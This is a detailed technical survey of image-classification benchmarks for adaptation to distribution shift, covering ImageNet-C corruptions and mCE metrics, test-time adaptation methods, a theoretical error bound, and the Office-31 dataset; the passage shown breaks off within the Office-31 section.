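# ImageNet-C, Office-31, OfficeHome, DomainNet and PointDA-10 as tests of adaptation to distribution shift

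## Distribution shift and what it means to adapt to it

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and its reported accuracy usually comes from test images of the same kind. In use, the images are often different. They may come from a cheaper camera, be degraded by fog or motion blur, or be drawings where the training set held photographs. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it must classify later is called *distribution shift*, and it can reduce accuracy sharply. In *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (2010), Saenko, Kulis and colleagues trained two standard classifiers of the time on one collection of pictures of 31 kinds of object and tested them on another collection of the same 31 kinds. Accuracy fell from 54% to 20% for one classifier and from 61% to 19% for the other.

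*Domain adaptation* aims to recover the lost accuracy using data of the new kind, which is often plentiful but unlabelled. Researchers compare adaptation methods on public benchmarks. Five that recur are ImageNet-C (photographs with artificial damage such as noise or fog), Office-31 and OfficeHome (everyday objects across different cameras and picture styles), DomainNet (six kinds of picture, from photographs to doodles) and PointDA-10 (three-dimensional objects stored as sets of points). Thopalli, Turaga and Thiagarajan ran a single method on all five in *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2022).

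The *source domain* supplies the labelled training data, and the *target domain* is the different data that the model must then classify. An ordered pair of domains is a *transfer task*, written source→target, so Art→Clipart and Clipart→Art are two tasks. The baseline is the *source-only model*, which is the model before any adaptation. A *target-supervised model*, trained on target labels, gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. *Negative transfer* occurs when adaptation leaves accuracy below that of the source-only model.

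### How two domains can differ

Formally, a domain is a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, which describes how often each input occurs with each label. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) and *PointDAN* (Qin, You and colleagues, 2019) both define shift as a difference between the source and target joint distributions. The joint distribution can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

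*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) introduces the problem with the example of a spam filter that was trained on existing users' mail and now has to work for a new user.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the labelling rule P(y|x) stays the same. The new user works in a hospital and receives messages about rotas and drug trials that rarely appeared in the training mail, but everyone would agree on which of them are spam.

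Under *label shift*, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose a word occurs in 30% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail. If spam makes up 20% of all mail, a message containing that word is spam with probability 0.43. If spam makes up 60%, the probability is 0.82, so the best prediction for the same message changes from ordinary mail to spam.

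A *change in the labelling rule* gives the same input a different correct label. For example, the old users marked a shop's newsletter as spam, but the new user subscribed to it on purpose.

Real shifts mix these types. ImageNet-C comes closest to a pure change of inputs, because Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, corrupted existing test images and kept their labels, so the class frequencies stayed the same. In PointDA-10, by contrast, tables make up 9% of the training objects in one domain and 34% in another, and the shapes differ too. Between photographs and sketches, the change is mostly in P(x|y), how a given class looks. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, call this conditional shift.

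Unlabelled target data give information only about P(x), the distribution of inputs, in the target domain. Two new users of a spam filter could receive identical mail and disagree about whether a newsletter is spam, and no method that uses only the mail could detect the difference. Every adaptation method therefore rests on some assumption about what has stayed the same between domains.

### Which data a method may use, and when

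Four settings aim for high accuracy on the target domain but differ in what they allow. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, none of them permits target labels.

*Unsupervised domain adaptation* (UDA) trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, before the model is deployed. It is the least restrictive of the four settings because the method can compare the two domains directly and keep using correct source labels to check its predictions.

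*Source-free adaptation* starts from a trained source model and unlabelled target data, without access to the source data. One motive is privacy, for instance when the model was trained on hospital records. Another is the size of the source data. In *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) give the example of VisDA-C, an image benchmark whose source set takes up about 7,900 megabytes, compared with 173 for a model trained on it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since Thopalli and colleagues also keep a summary of the source features, under two megabytes, which is no longer source data but is more than the model alone.

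*Test-time adaptation* is source-free adaptation done while the model is in use, often batch by batch. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defines a strict version in which the method has only the model's parameters and the incoming test data, and may not alter the original training. The paper distinguishes this from test-time training, where developers add a second, self-supervised task during source training so that the model can keep training on that task later. Under the strict definition, a method can be online, predicting each batch as it arrives, or offline, processing all the target data before predicting. The method in *Tent* had 44.0% error on ImageNet-C online and 42.3% offline.

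*Domain generalisation* allows no target data before the test. The developer trains a model on one or more source domains, aiming for robustness, and does not change it afterwards. ImageNet-C began as a test of this kind, and Hendrycks and Dietterich asked that networks not be trained on its corruptions. A method that adapts to the corrupted images at test time uses information that a fixed network never had, so a comparison of the two reflects differences in both method and permitted data.

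### Four mechanisms

Most of the methods tested on the five benchmarks combine a few basic operations.

*Matching feature distributions* is a UDA approach. It adds a training objective for a deep network's backbone, the pretrained part that turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The objective is to make source and target features similarly distributed, so that a classifier fitted to source features should also work on target features. Some methods minimise a statistical distance such as maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average features after a kernel has expanded them. Adversarial methods train a second network to identify which domain the features come from, and train the backbone to produce features that make this difficult.

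*Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics* requires neither labels nor gradient steps. Batch-normalisation layers subtract a mean from each feature channel and divide by a standard deviation. Both values normally come from the source data, but this method computes them on target batches instead. On CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart to ImageNet-C with smaller images, Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that it cut error at the highest severity from 40.8% to 17.3%.

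*Minimising prediction entropy* pushes a model towards confident predictions. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c. It is about 0.69 for an even split between two classes and 0.06 for a split of 99 to 1. TENT, by Wang and colleagues, re-estimates the normalisation statistics and then takes gradient steps that lower the entropy. These steps change only a scale and a shift per channel, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.

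On CIFAR-10-C the entropy steps lowered error further, to 14.3%, but most of TENT's total gain there came from the statistics. Relying on confidence is also risky when the source model is mostly wrong. With handwritten digits as source and photographed house numbers as target, TENT raised error from the source-only model's 71.3% to 79.8%, a case of negative transfer. A UDA method with access to the source data reached 38.7%. Later variants try to limit this damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA as updating only on examples whose entropy is already below a threshold. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) still lists accumulating errors as a risk of the approach.

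*Training on pseudo-labels* treats the model's predictions on target data as if they were correct labels. Liang and colleagues' method, SHOT, freezes the final classifier and retrains the feature extractor. It computes an average feature for each class over the target data and gives every example the label of the nearest average. It then recomputes the averages and labels once, and trains on the resulting labels.

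SHOT also minimises entropy, but a model can reach zero entropy by assigning every input to the same class. SHOT therefore adds a loss term that favours variety in the predictions across the target data as a whole. This term is smallest when the model predicts all classes equally often, which suits a balanced benchmark but fits poorly with label shift, where the correct predictions are not equally spread. Pseudo-labels have a similar weakness. Qin and colleagues observed that common classes could dominate pseudo-labelling and errors could build up in the rare ones.

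### A bound on target error

Ben-David and colleagues asked when low error on the source domain gives any assurance about the target. Their answer is for two-class problems. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on source and target. Then for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two classifiers disagree on source data and how often they disagree on target data. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that a single classifier in H can achieve. The classifier that achieves it is the best joint classifier, h*.

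The proof first bounds the target error of h by the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, this rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these bounds gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* on the source and the target.

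The first term can be estimated from labelled source data. The second can be estimated from unlabelled samples of both domains, though this adds another term, which shrinks as the samples grow. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Adversarial feature matching includes such a classifier in training and learns features that make the two domains hard for it to tell apart. The third term can't be estimated because it depends on target labels, which are unavailable in this problem.

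The bound is a weak numerical guarantee for modern networks. A large network can distinguish a doodle from a photograph almost every time, so ½ d is close to 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound is useful for showing what has to go right for adaptation to work.

If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, so good source performance is no reason to expect good target performance. This can happen because H is too limited or because the two domains' labelling rules conflict. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of the mail in both domains, and the old users count them as spam while the new user does not. Any filter that looks only at the message misclassifies each newsletter in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.10. A filter that is perfect on the source misclassifies at least 10% of the target mail, and neither more source data nor closer matching of the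 inputs will help.

λ depends on the features, so a method that drives down the other terms can raise it. Zhao and colleagues show this with an example on the number line. Source points lie evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and target points lie evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both, so λ is 0. Shifting the source points up by one and the target points down by one makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1, which removes the divergence. But the upper half is now class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Every classifier on the new features has source and target errors that add up to 1, so reducing the source error increases the target error, and λ is now 1.

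Label shift makes this problem unavoidable for exact matching. If source and target features have the same distribution, a classifier must predict each class at the same rate in both domains. Where spam is 20% of source mail and 60% of target mail, a filter with no source errors will mark 20% of the target mail as spam and misclassify at least 40% of the target mail. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) generalizes this result: with perfectly matched features and no source error, target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the two sets of class frequencies. Good matching is therefore no evidence of good classification, which can only be checked by scoring the adapted model against target labels that the method did not use. Benchmarks supply these labels.

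### The five benchmarks side by side

A benchmark with n domains has n(n − 1) transfer tasks, one for each ordered pair of source and target domains. ImageNet-C instead has a single source, clean ImageNet photographs, and 75 targets, one for each of 15 corruptions at each of five severity levels.

Published sizes conflict for two of the datasets. Saenko and colleagues counted 4,652 images in Office-31, probably including pictures of 17 individual products that later users left out; Thopalli and colleagues give the usual figure of 4,110. For DomainNet, *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a total of 569,010 in a table, but the parts listed in its text add up to 596,000, so two digits in the table are probably transposed.

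| Benchmark | Year | Input | Classes | Domains | Size | Transfer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 2019 | Photographs with synthetic corruptions | 1,000 | 1 clean source, 75 corrupted targets | 50,000 images in each of 75 versions | 75 |
| Office-31 | 2010 | Photographs of office objects | 31 | 3 | 4,110 images | 6 |
| OfficeHome | 2017 | Photographs, art and clip art of everyday objects | 65 | 4 | about 15,500 images | 12 |
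| DomainNet | 2018 (published 2019) | Photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics, doodles | 345 | 6 | about 596,000 images | 30 |
| PointDA-10 | 2019 | 3D point clouds | 10 | 3 | 27,671 training and 5,117 test objects | 6 |

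## ImageNet-C: known objects in corrupted images

ImageNet contains labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million for training and 50,000 for validation. ImageNet-C pairs each validation image with corrupted versions, so if a model recognises the clean version but not a corrupted one, the corruption must be the cause. The cause of an error is harder to isolate in the other four benchmarks, because their domains contain different pictures or objects.

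### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted their 15 corruptions into four groups. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, which appears in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that bit errors can cause. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and one moving quickly towards its subject. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital group contains changes in contrast, elastic distortion (stretching or squeezing small regions of the image), pixelation and JPEG compression.

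The corruptions range from barely noticeable to so severe that the image is nearly unrecognisable. The full benchmark holds 3.75 million images. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a severity, so that every image gets its own pattern of fog, for example. They supplied four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation. Researchers can tune a method on these and keep the other 15 for the final test.

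The selection of corruptions has gaps and overlaps. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) pointed out that it includes three noises and four blurs but no occlusion, translation or rotation. They trained small networks on five broad animal classes from ImageNet, each with one kind of noise added to the training images. A network trained without noise kept between 79% and 87% of its clean accuracy on noisy images, depending on the noise. A network trained on any one of three noises kept at least 96% on all three, and the results for the four blurs were similar.

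That probably holds only partly for the full benchmark. If it held completely, seven of the 15 corruptions would test little more than two abilities. But in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions. With all 1,000 classes included, the models mostly became robust only to the corruptions they were trained on.

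Scores on the downloaded ImageNet-C files and scores on regenerated images are not exactly comparable, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs. JPEG compression discards fine detail such as pixel noise, so a saved image with Gaussian noise differs slightly from the output of the corruption code. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, applied the corruptions in memory instead and warned that this can change results, especially for high-frequency corruptions. Taori and colleagues tested models on both versions for the same reason.

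### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. For a classifier f and a set of corruptions C, it is

E_{c∼C} [ P(f(c(x)) = y) ],

the probability that f still gives the correct label y for an image x after a corruption c drawn at random from C. Ideally, the draw reflects how often each corruption occurs in the world. The benchmark weights its 15 corruptions equally, so its average describes a world in which frosted glass is as common as a change in brightness.

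Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. An attacker who knows the classifier looks for the small change δ that does the most harm, and the measure is the accuracy that remains:

min_{‖δ‖<b} P(f(x + δ) = y),

where b limits the size of the change. Nobody designs fog to exploit a network's weak points, so a model can cope well with fog and still fail against an attacker. The reverse also happens. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks and found that it made more errors in fog than AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. The attack training had also cost it ordinary accuracy. It misclassified 46.2% of clean images, compared with 23.9% for a normal ResNet-50.

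### From error rates to mCE

Let E_{s,c} be a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and let A_{s,c} be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s A_{s,c},

expressed as a percentage, with both sums over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

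Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (A_{s,c} − A_clean).

The relative mCE is an average over the 15 corruptions that compares how much error they add to each model. The table gives Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for ResNet-50.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50: corruption error | ResNet-50: relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
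| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
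| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

The 15 rounded corruption errors average 76.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7, a difference small enough for rounding to explain.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, and its own error rate averages about 61% over all corruptions. Its error rate for one corruption is the corruption error multiplied by AlexNet's error rate, which gives 0.57 × 56.5, or about 32%, for brightness and 0.80 × 88.6, or about 71%, for Gaussian noise. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles better. One percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 points for impulse noise.

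From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0, because ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on corrupted images but its error rate rises more from clean images to corrupted ones. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and an average of 78.9% of corrupted ones, an increase of about 35 points. ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% to about 61%, an increase of about 37 points. Its advantage over AlexNet is almost 20 points on clean images and 18 on corrupted ones. With JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error is 47% and AlexNet's is 61%, but compression adds 23 points to ResNet-50's error and only 17 to AlexNet's.

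Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks. However, the relative measure somewhat penalizes accurate models, because they have more accuracy to lose. AlexNet's accuracy can fall by at most 56.5 points and ResNet-50's by 76.1, and under impulse noise AlexNet is already close to its limit. Some other networks improved on both measures. DenseNet-121, which has more connections between its layers, made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but had an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8.

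Averaging over such different corruptions also shows when a fix suits only a few of them. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard denoising program on the images before classifying them, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program also smoothed away useful detail in images that had no noise.

### A test for fixed models, reused for adaptation

ImageNet-C was meant to test models whose training is finished and that classify one image at a time. An earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), prohibited training on the benchmark's corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this and asks researchers who do it to say so clearly.

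In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues argued that testing images one at a time underestimates what a model can do in many applications. A car's camera in a hailstorm or a factory camera with a dirty lens produces many images with the same corruption, and a model could adapt to them. They proposed reporting mCE for three cases: no adaptation, adaptation to batches of eight images with the same corruption and severity, and adaptation to all 50,000 such images.

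Adaptation papers usually report a simpler measure, the plain error rate at severity 5. This reduces the 75 targets to 15 and keeps only the strongest damage, so the numbers look much worse. In *The Norm Must Go On*, Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021) lowered a network's error at severity 5 from 86.2% to 77.3% by re-estimating its normalisation statistics. ImageNet-C scores are comparable only when they use the same measure and severities, so this 77.3% can't be compared with ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7, which covers all five severities.

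### What new normalisation statistics can repair

Corruption changes the mean and variance of a network's feature channels. If batch normalisation keeps using the source values, the later layers receive inputs on an unfamiliar scale. Schneider and colleagues replaced the stored values with a weighted average of old and new ones. For the mean, the formula is

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_source + n/(N + n) · μ_target,

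where n is the number of target images in the batch and N sets how much trust the old value keeps, as if it came from N images. The variance follows the same rule. With N = 0 the method ignores the old statistics, which is risky when the batch is small.

Adapting to all 50,000 images of a given corruption and severity lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2. Most of that gain took only 16 to 32 images, after which the score levelled off. With N = 16, a single image lowered mCE to 71.4. One image can help because each channel's statistics also average over all positions in the image. With N = 0, matching the unadapted model took about eight images.

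Adaptation also added to the gains from better training methods. AugMix trains on images that combine several simple alterations, such as shifts and colour changes. DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through a second network whose internal computations have been distorted. Schneider and colleagues adapted models trained with both methods, including a version of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50.

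| Model | mCE without adaptation | Batches of 8 | Large batches or the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

Schneider and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C from 60.8% to 49.3% by using new means and variances. The network's error on clean images is about 24%, so this recovered just under a third of the lost accuracy. They inferred that differences in these statistics explain most of the damage and that the features the network relies on survive in the corrupted images, but their accuracy figures support a weaker claim. Part of the remaining loss may come from the features themselves. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) examines features under Gaussian noise and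 fog and finds that robust ones become scarcer in the deeper layers of a network.

The method also depends on every batch containing a single kind of corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, re-estimation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one mean and one variance can't correct for fog and impulse noise at the same time. Long streams in which the corruption changes gradually or repeatedly are an intermediate case between single-corruption batches and fully shuffled ones.

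Pretraining on a very large collection of images removed the benefit of re-estimation. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, re-estimation lowered mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it lowered mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6. For a larger version, it raised mCE from 45.7 to 47.3, a case of negative transfer. Web photographs already include many blurred and compressed images, which is one reason later tests such as LAION-C use less familiar distortions.

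Large batches are not always available, so Mirza and colleagues adapted to one image at a time. Their method, DUA, makes a small batch from each image by flipping, cropping and rotating it, then moves the stored statistics a short way towards those of the batch. The steps shrink as more images arrive, down to a fixed minimum, so the early images change the statistics most and the values then settle. At severity 5, DUA reached 78.2% error on ImageNet-C, almost as good as the 77.3% from re-estimating the statistics on the entire test set. All of these scores date from 2020 and 2021 and come from adapting normalisation statistics alone, so they don't indicate the best results that adaptation reaches today.

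### Training augmentations that resemble the test

The lowest scores above belong to models trained with *augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of images to the training set. *Suppress and Diversify* still describes it as a dominant approach to corruption robustness in 2026. Researchers usually leave the 15 test corruptions out of their augmentations to keep the test fair, but Mintun and colleagues showed that this may not be enough. They trained some networks on images made by overlaying shifted copies of the same picture, which looks much like motion blur, and others on images with changed colours. Neither group trained on motion blur itself, but the first did far better on motion-blurred test images.

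To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues compared a network's features before and after each transformation t:

f(t) = E_x [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ],

where g(x) stands for the features of image x. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest f among many sampled augmentations. They used the nearest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. In a trial that mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training images, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it.

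Mintun and colleagues tried 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations on CIFAR-10-C. A smaller distance generally went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. However, CIFAR-10-C images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich had warned in 2018 that results at that size do not predict robustness on larger images, so the test on ImageNet itself was more important.

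Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 that least resembled the 15 in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost the same error on the new set, ImageNet-C̄ (read "ImageNet-C-bar"), as on ImageNet-C. The table shows gains as percentage-point reductions in error relative to ordinary training.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
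|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, kept only an eighth of its gain on the 10 new corruptions. AugMix, which uses a broader range of alterations, kept about 60%. The new set is not simply harder, since several models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as larger training sets, showed no consistent drop. The average error on the new set still depends heavily on which corruptions it includes. Without two of the 10, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

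These results also cast doubt on tuning with the four development corruptions. Two of them, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble test corruptions, so tuning on them is unlikely to reveal that a method will fail on different ones. Schneider and colleagues used all four to choose N for small batches. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out corruptions that differ from those used in development, just as researchers hold out test images.

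### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

All the corruptions so far are computer-generated. Taori and colleagues examined whether models that resist them also do better on unmodified images from a new source. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2 (a new test set collected to reproduce the original), ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) and two sets of video frames.

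More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on ImageNet, using only models without any special robustness training. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

If ordinary models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 63% on the shifted set, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that reaches 65% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 2 points. Relative mCE serves a similar purpose, but it subtracts clean error directly, without accounting for the drop that is normal for a model of that accuracy.

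Robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and not at all on ObjectNet (−0.01). The correlations were higher on the two sets of video frames (0.61 and 0.52). ImageNetV2 left little effective robustness to predict, because ordinary accuracy explained practically all the variation among standard models. Even the most notable exceptions among the accurate models did only about 2 points better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. The weak correlation shows that training against noise and blur does not prepare a model for a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, but it is weaker evidence about photographs that are actually noisy or blurred.

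Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr to test whether improvements on ImageNet-C carry over to real blur. They found that every type of training or model change that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. For ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs from 65% to 45%. It reduced the error on the real blurry photographs from 58.7% to 51.7%, a drop about a third as large.

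Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The same training lowered ResNet-50's error there from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues accept this result, and by their own measure the model had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. The two groups differ mainly over how much weight to give it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as strong support for synthetic benchmarks, while Taori and colleagues emphasise that most of the natural shifts they tested show no such benefit.

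Other results from Hendrycks and colleagues support the more cautious reading. They trained classifiers on pictures of shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France. With ordinary training, error rose from 27.2% in North America to 56.7% in France. Error in France was 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment, which was worse than no augmentation. Training on images with damaged pixels did little to help classifiers handle differences in architecture and shop design.

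Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two groups may disagree because their images differed in how closely they resembled the synthetic corruptions. Gains should carry over to natural images that look like the corruptions and fade on others. Mintun and colleagues did not test this on natural data, but it fits the clear benefit found on blurry photographs and the near absence of one on French shopfronts.

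Most of this evidence concerns models that stay fixed at test time. Schneider and colleagues also tested their adaptation method, re-estimation, on natural shifts. It lowered ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C by 11.5 points, but its error on ImageNet-R by only 3.9 points and on ObjectNet by 2.2, and it did not help on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, error stayed above 99%. The method removes an offset that many images share, such as the effect of the same fog or noise. ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in many unrelated ways, which leaves little common offset to remove.

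## Office-31 and OfficeHome: everyday objects across cameras and picture styles

ImageNet-C changes the quality of a photograph but keeps its subject the same, whereas the domains of Office-31 and OfficeHome share little more than their class names. One domain may show a stapler in a catalogue picture and another may show a different stapler in a webcam shot, so viewpoint, background, lighting and often the object itself change together. Both datasets are small and easy to run experiments on, and Office-31 in particular became a routine choice. *Adaptiope* (Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, 2021) examined 14 adaptation papers from CVPR 2020, a leading computer vision conference, and found that 78% reported results on Office-31.

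### Product pictures, an SLR camera and a webcam

Saenko and colleagues built Office-31 with indoor robots in mind. A robot could learn to recognise objects from pictures on the web, where labelled examples are plentiful, and then have to recognise them through a cheap camera. The 31 classes are office objects such as backpacks, bookcases, staplers and trash cans.

The Amazon domain contains about 90 product pictures per class from amazon.com, with studio lighting and usually one standard angle. For the other two domains, Saenko and colleagues photographed the same five objects in each class from several angles with two cameras. The DSLR images, taken with a digital SLR camera, have 4,288 × 2,848 pixels and little noise. The Webcam images, taken with a simple webcam, have 640 × 480 pixels, visible noise and poor colour balance.

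The usual total of 4,110 consists of 2,817 Amazon images, 795 Webcam images and 498 DSLR images. The original total of 4,652 is 542 higher, probably because it included pictures of the 17 individual products, about 34 from the web and 534 from the SLR camera. The match isn't exact, however, and the 2010 paper lists 423 DSLR images where later users count 498. The dataset's web page, *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, still gives 4,652, and *Energy-Based Pseudo-Label Refining for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does too. Papers that give the higher figure probably repeat the original count but test on the same 4,110 images as everyone else.

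The classifier whose accuracy fell from 54% to 20% in 2010 was a support vector machine that used a "bag of words", a count of how often each of a fixed set of small visual patterns occurs in a picture. Saenko and colleagues also tested individual pairs of domains with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. It was 33% accurate when trained and tested on Amazon pictures but 3% accurate on Amazon→Webcam, about the same as random guessing among 31 classes. Accuracy fell even between the two cameras, from 34% to 14% on Webcam→DSLR and from 31% to 25% on DSLR→Webcam.

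Their adaptation method raised Amazon→Webcam from 3% to 44%, and a variant reached 48%. However, both versions used three labelled webcam images per class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on those images alone reached 43%, so most of the recovery came from the target labels. Later researchers mostly dropped these labels, which made Office-31 a test of unsupervised adaptation.

### Two domains with the same objects

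*Learning Sampling Policies for Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the standard protocol for the six transfer tasks. A method trains on all the labelled source images and all the unlabelled target images, and researchers then score it on those same target images. The score therefore measures how well the method classifies target images it has already trained on, which is easier than classifying new pictures from the same webcam.

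Two of the six Office-31 tasks are almost solved before adaptation starts. In Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's experiments, a source-only ResNet-50 reached 96.3% on DSLR→Webcam and 99.1% on Webcam→DSLR. This is partly because features from a network pretrained on ImageNet vary much less with resolution and colour balance than the simple visual features used in 2010. It is also because Saenko and colleagues photographed the same 155 objects, five in each of 31 classes, for both domains. A model trained on Webcam has therefore already seen every DSLR object with its label, so the task is closer to recognising a familiar object than to recognising a new member of a class. Venkateswara and colleagues left DSLR out of the reported results of one experiment in 2017 because it differed so little from Webcam.

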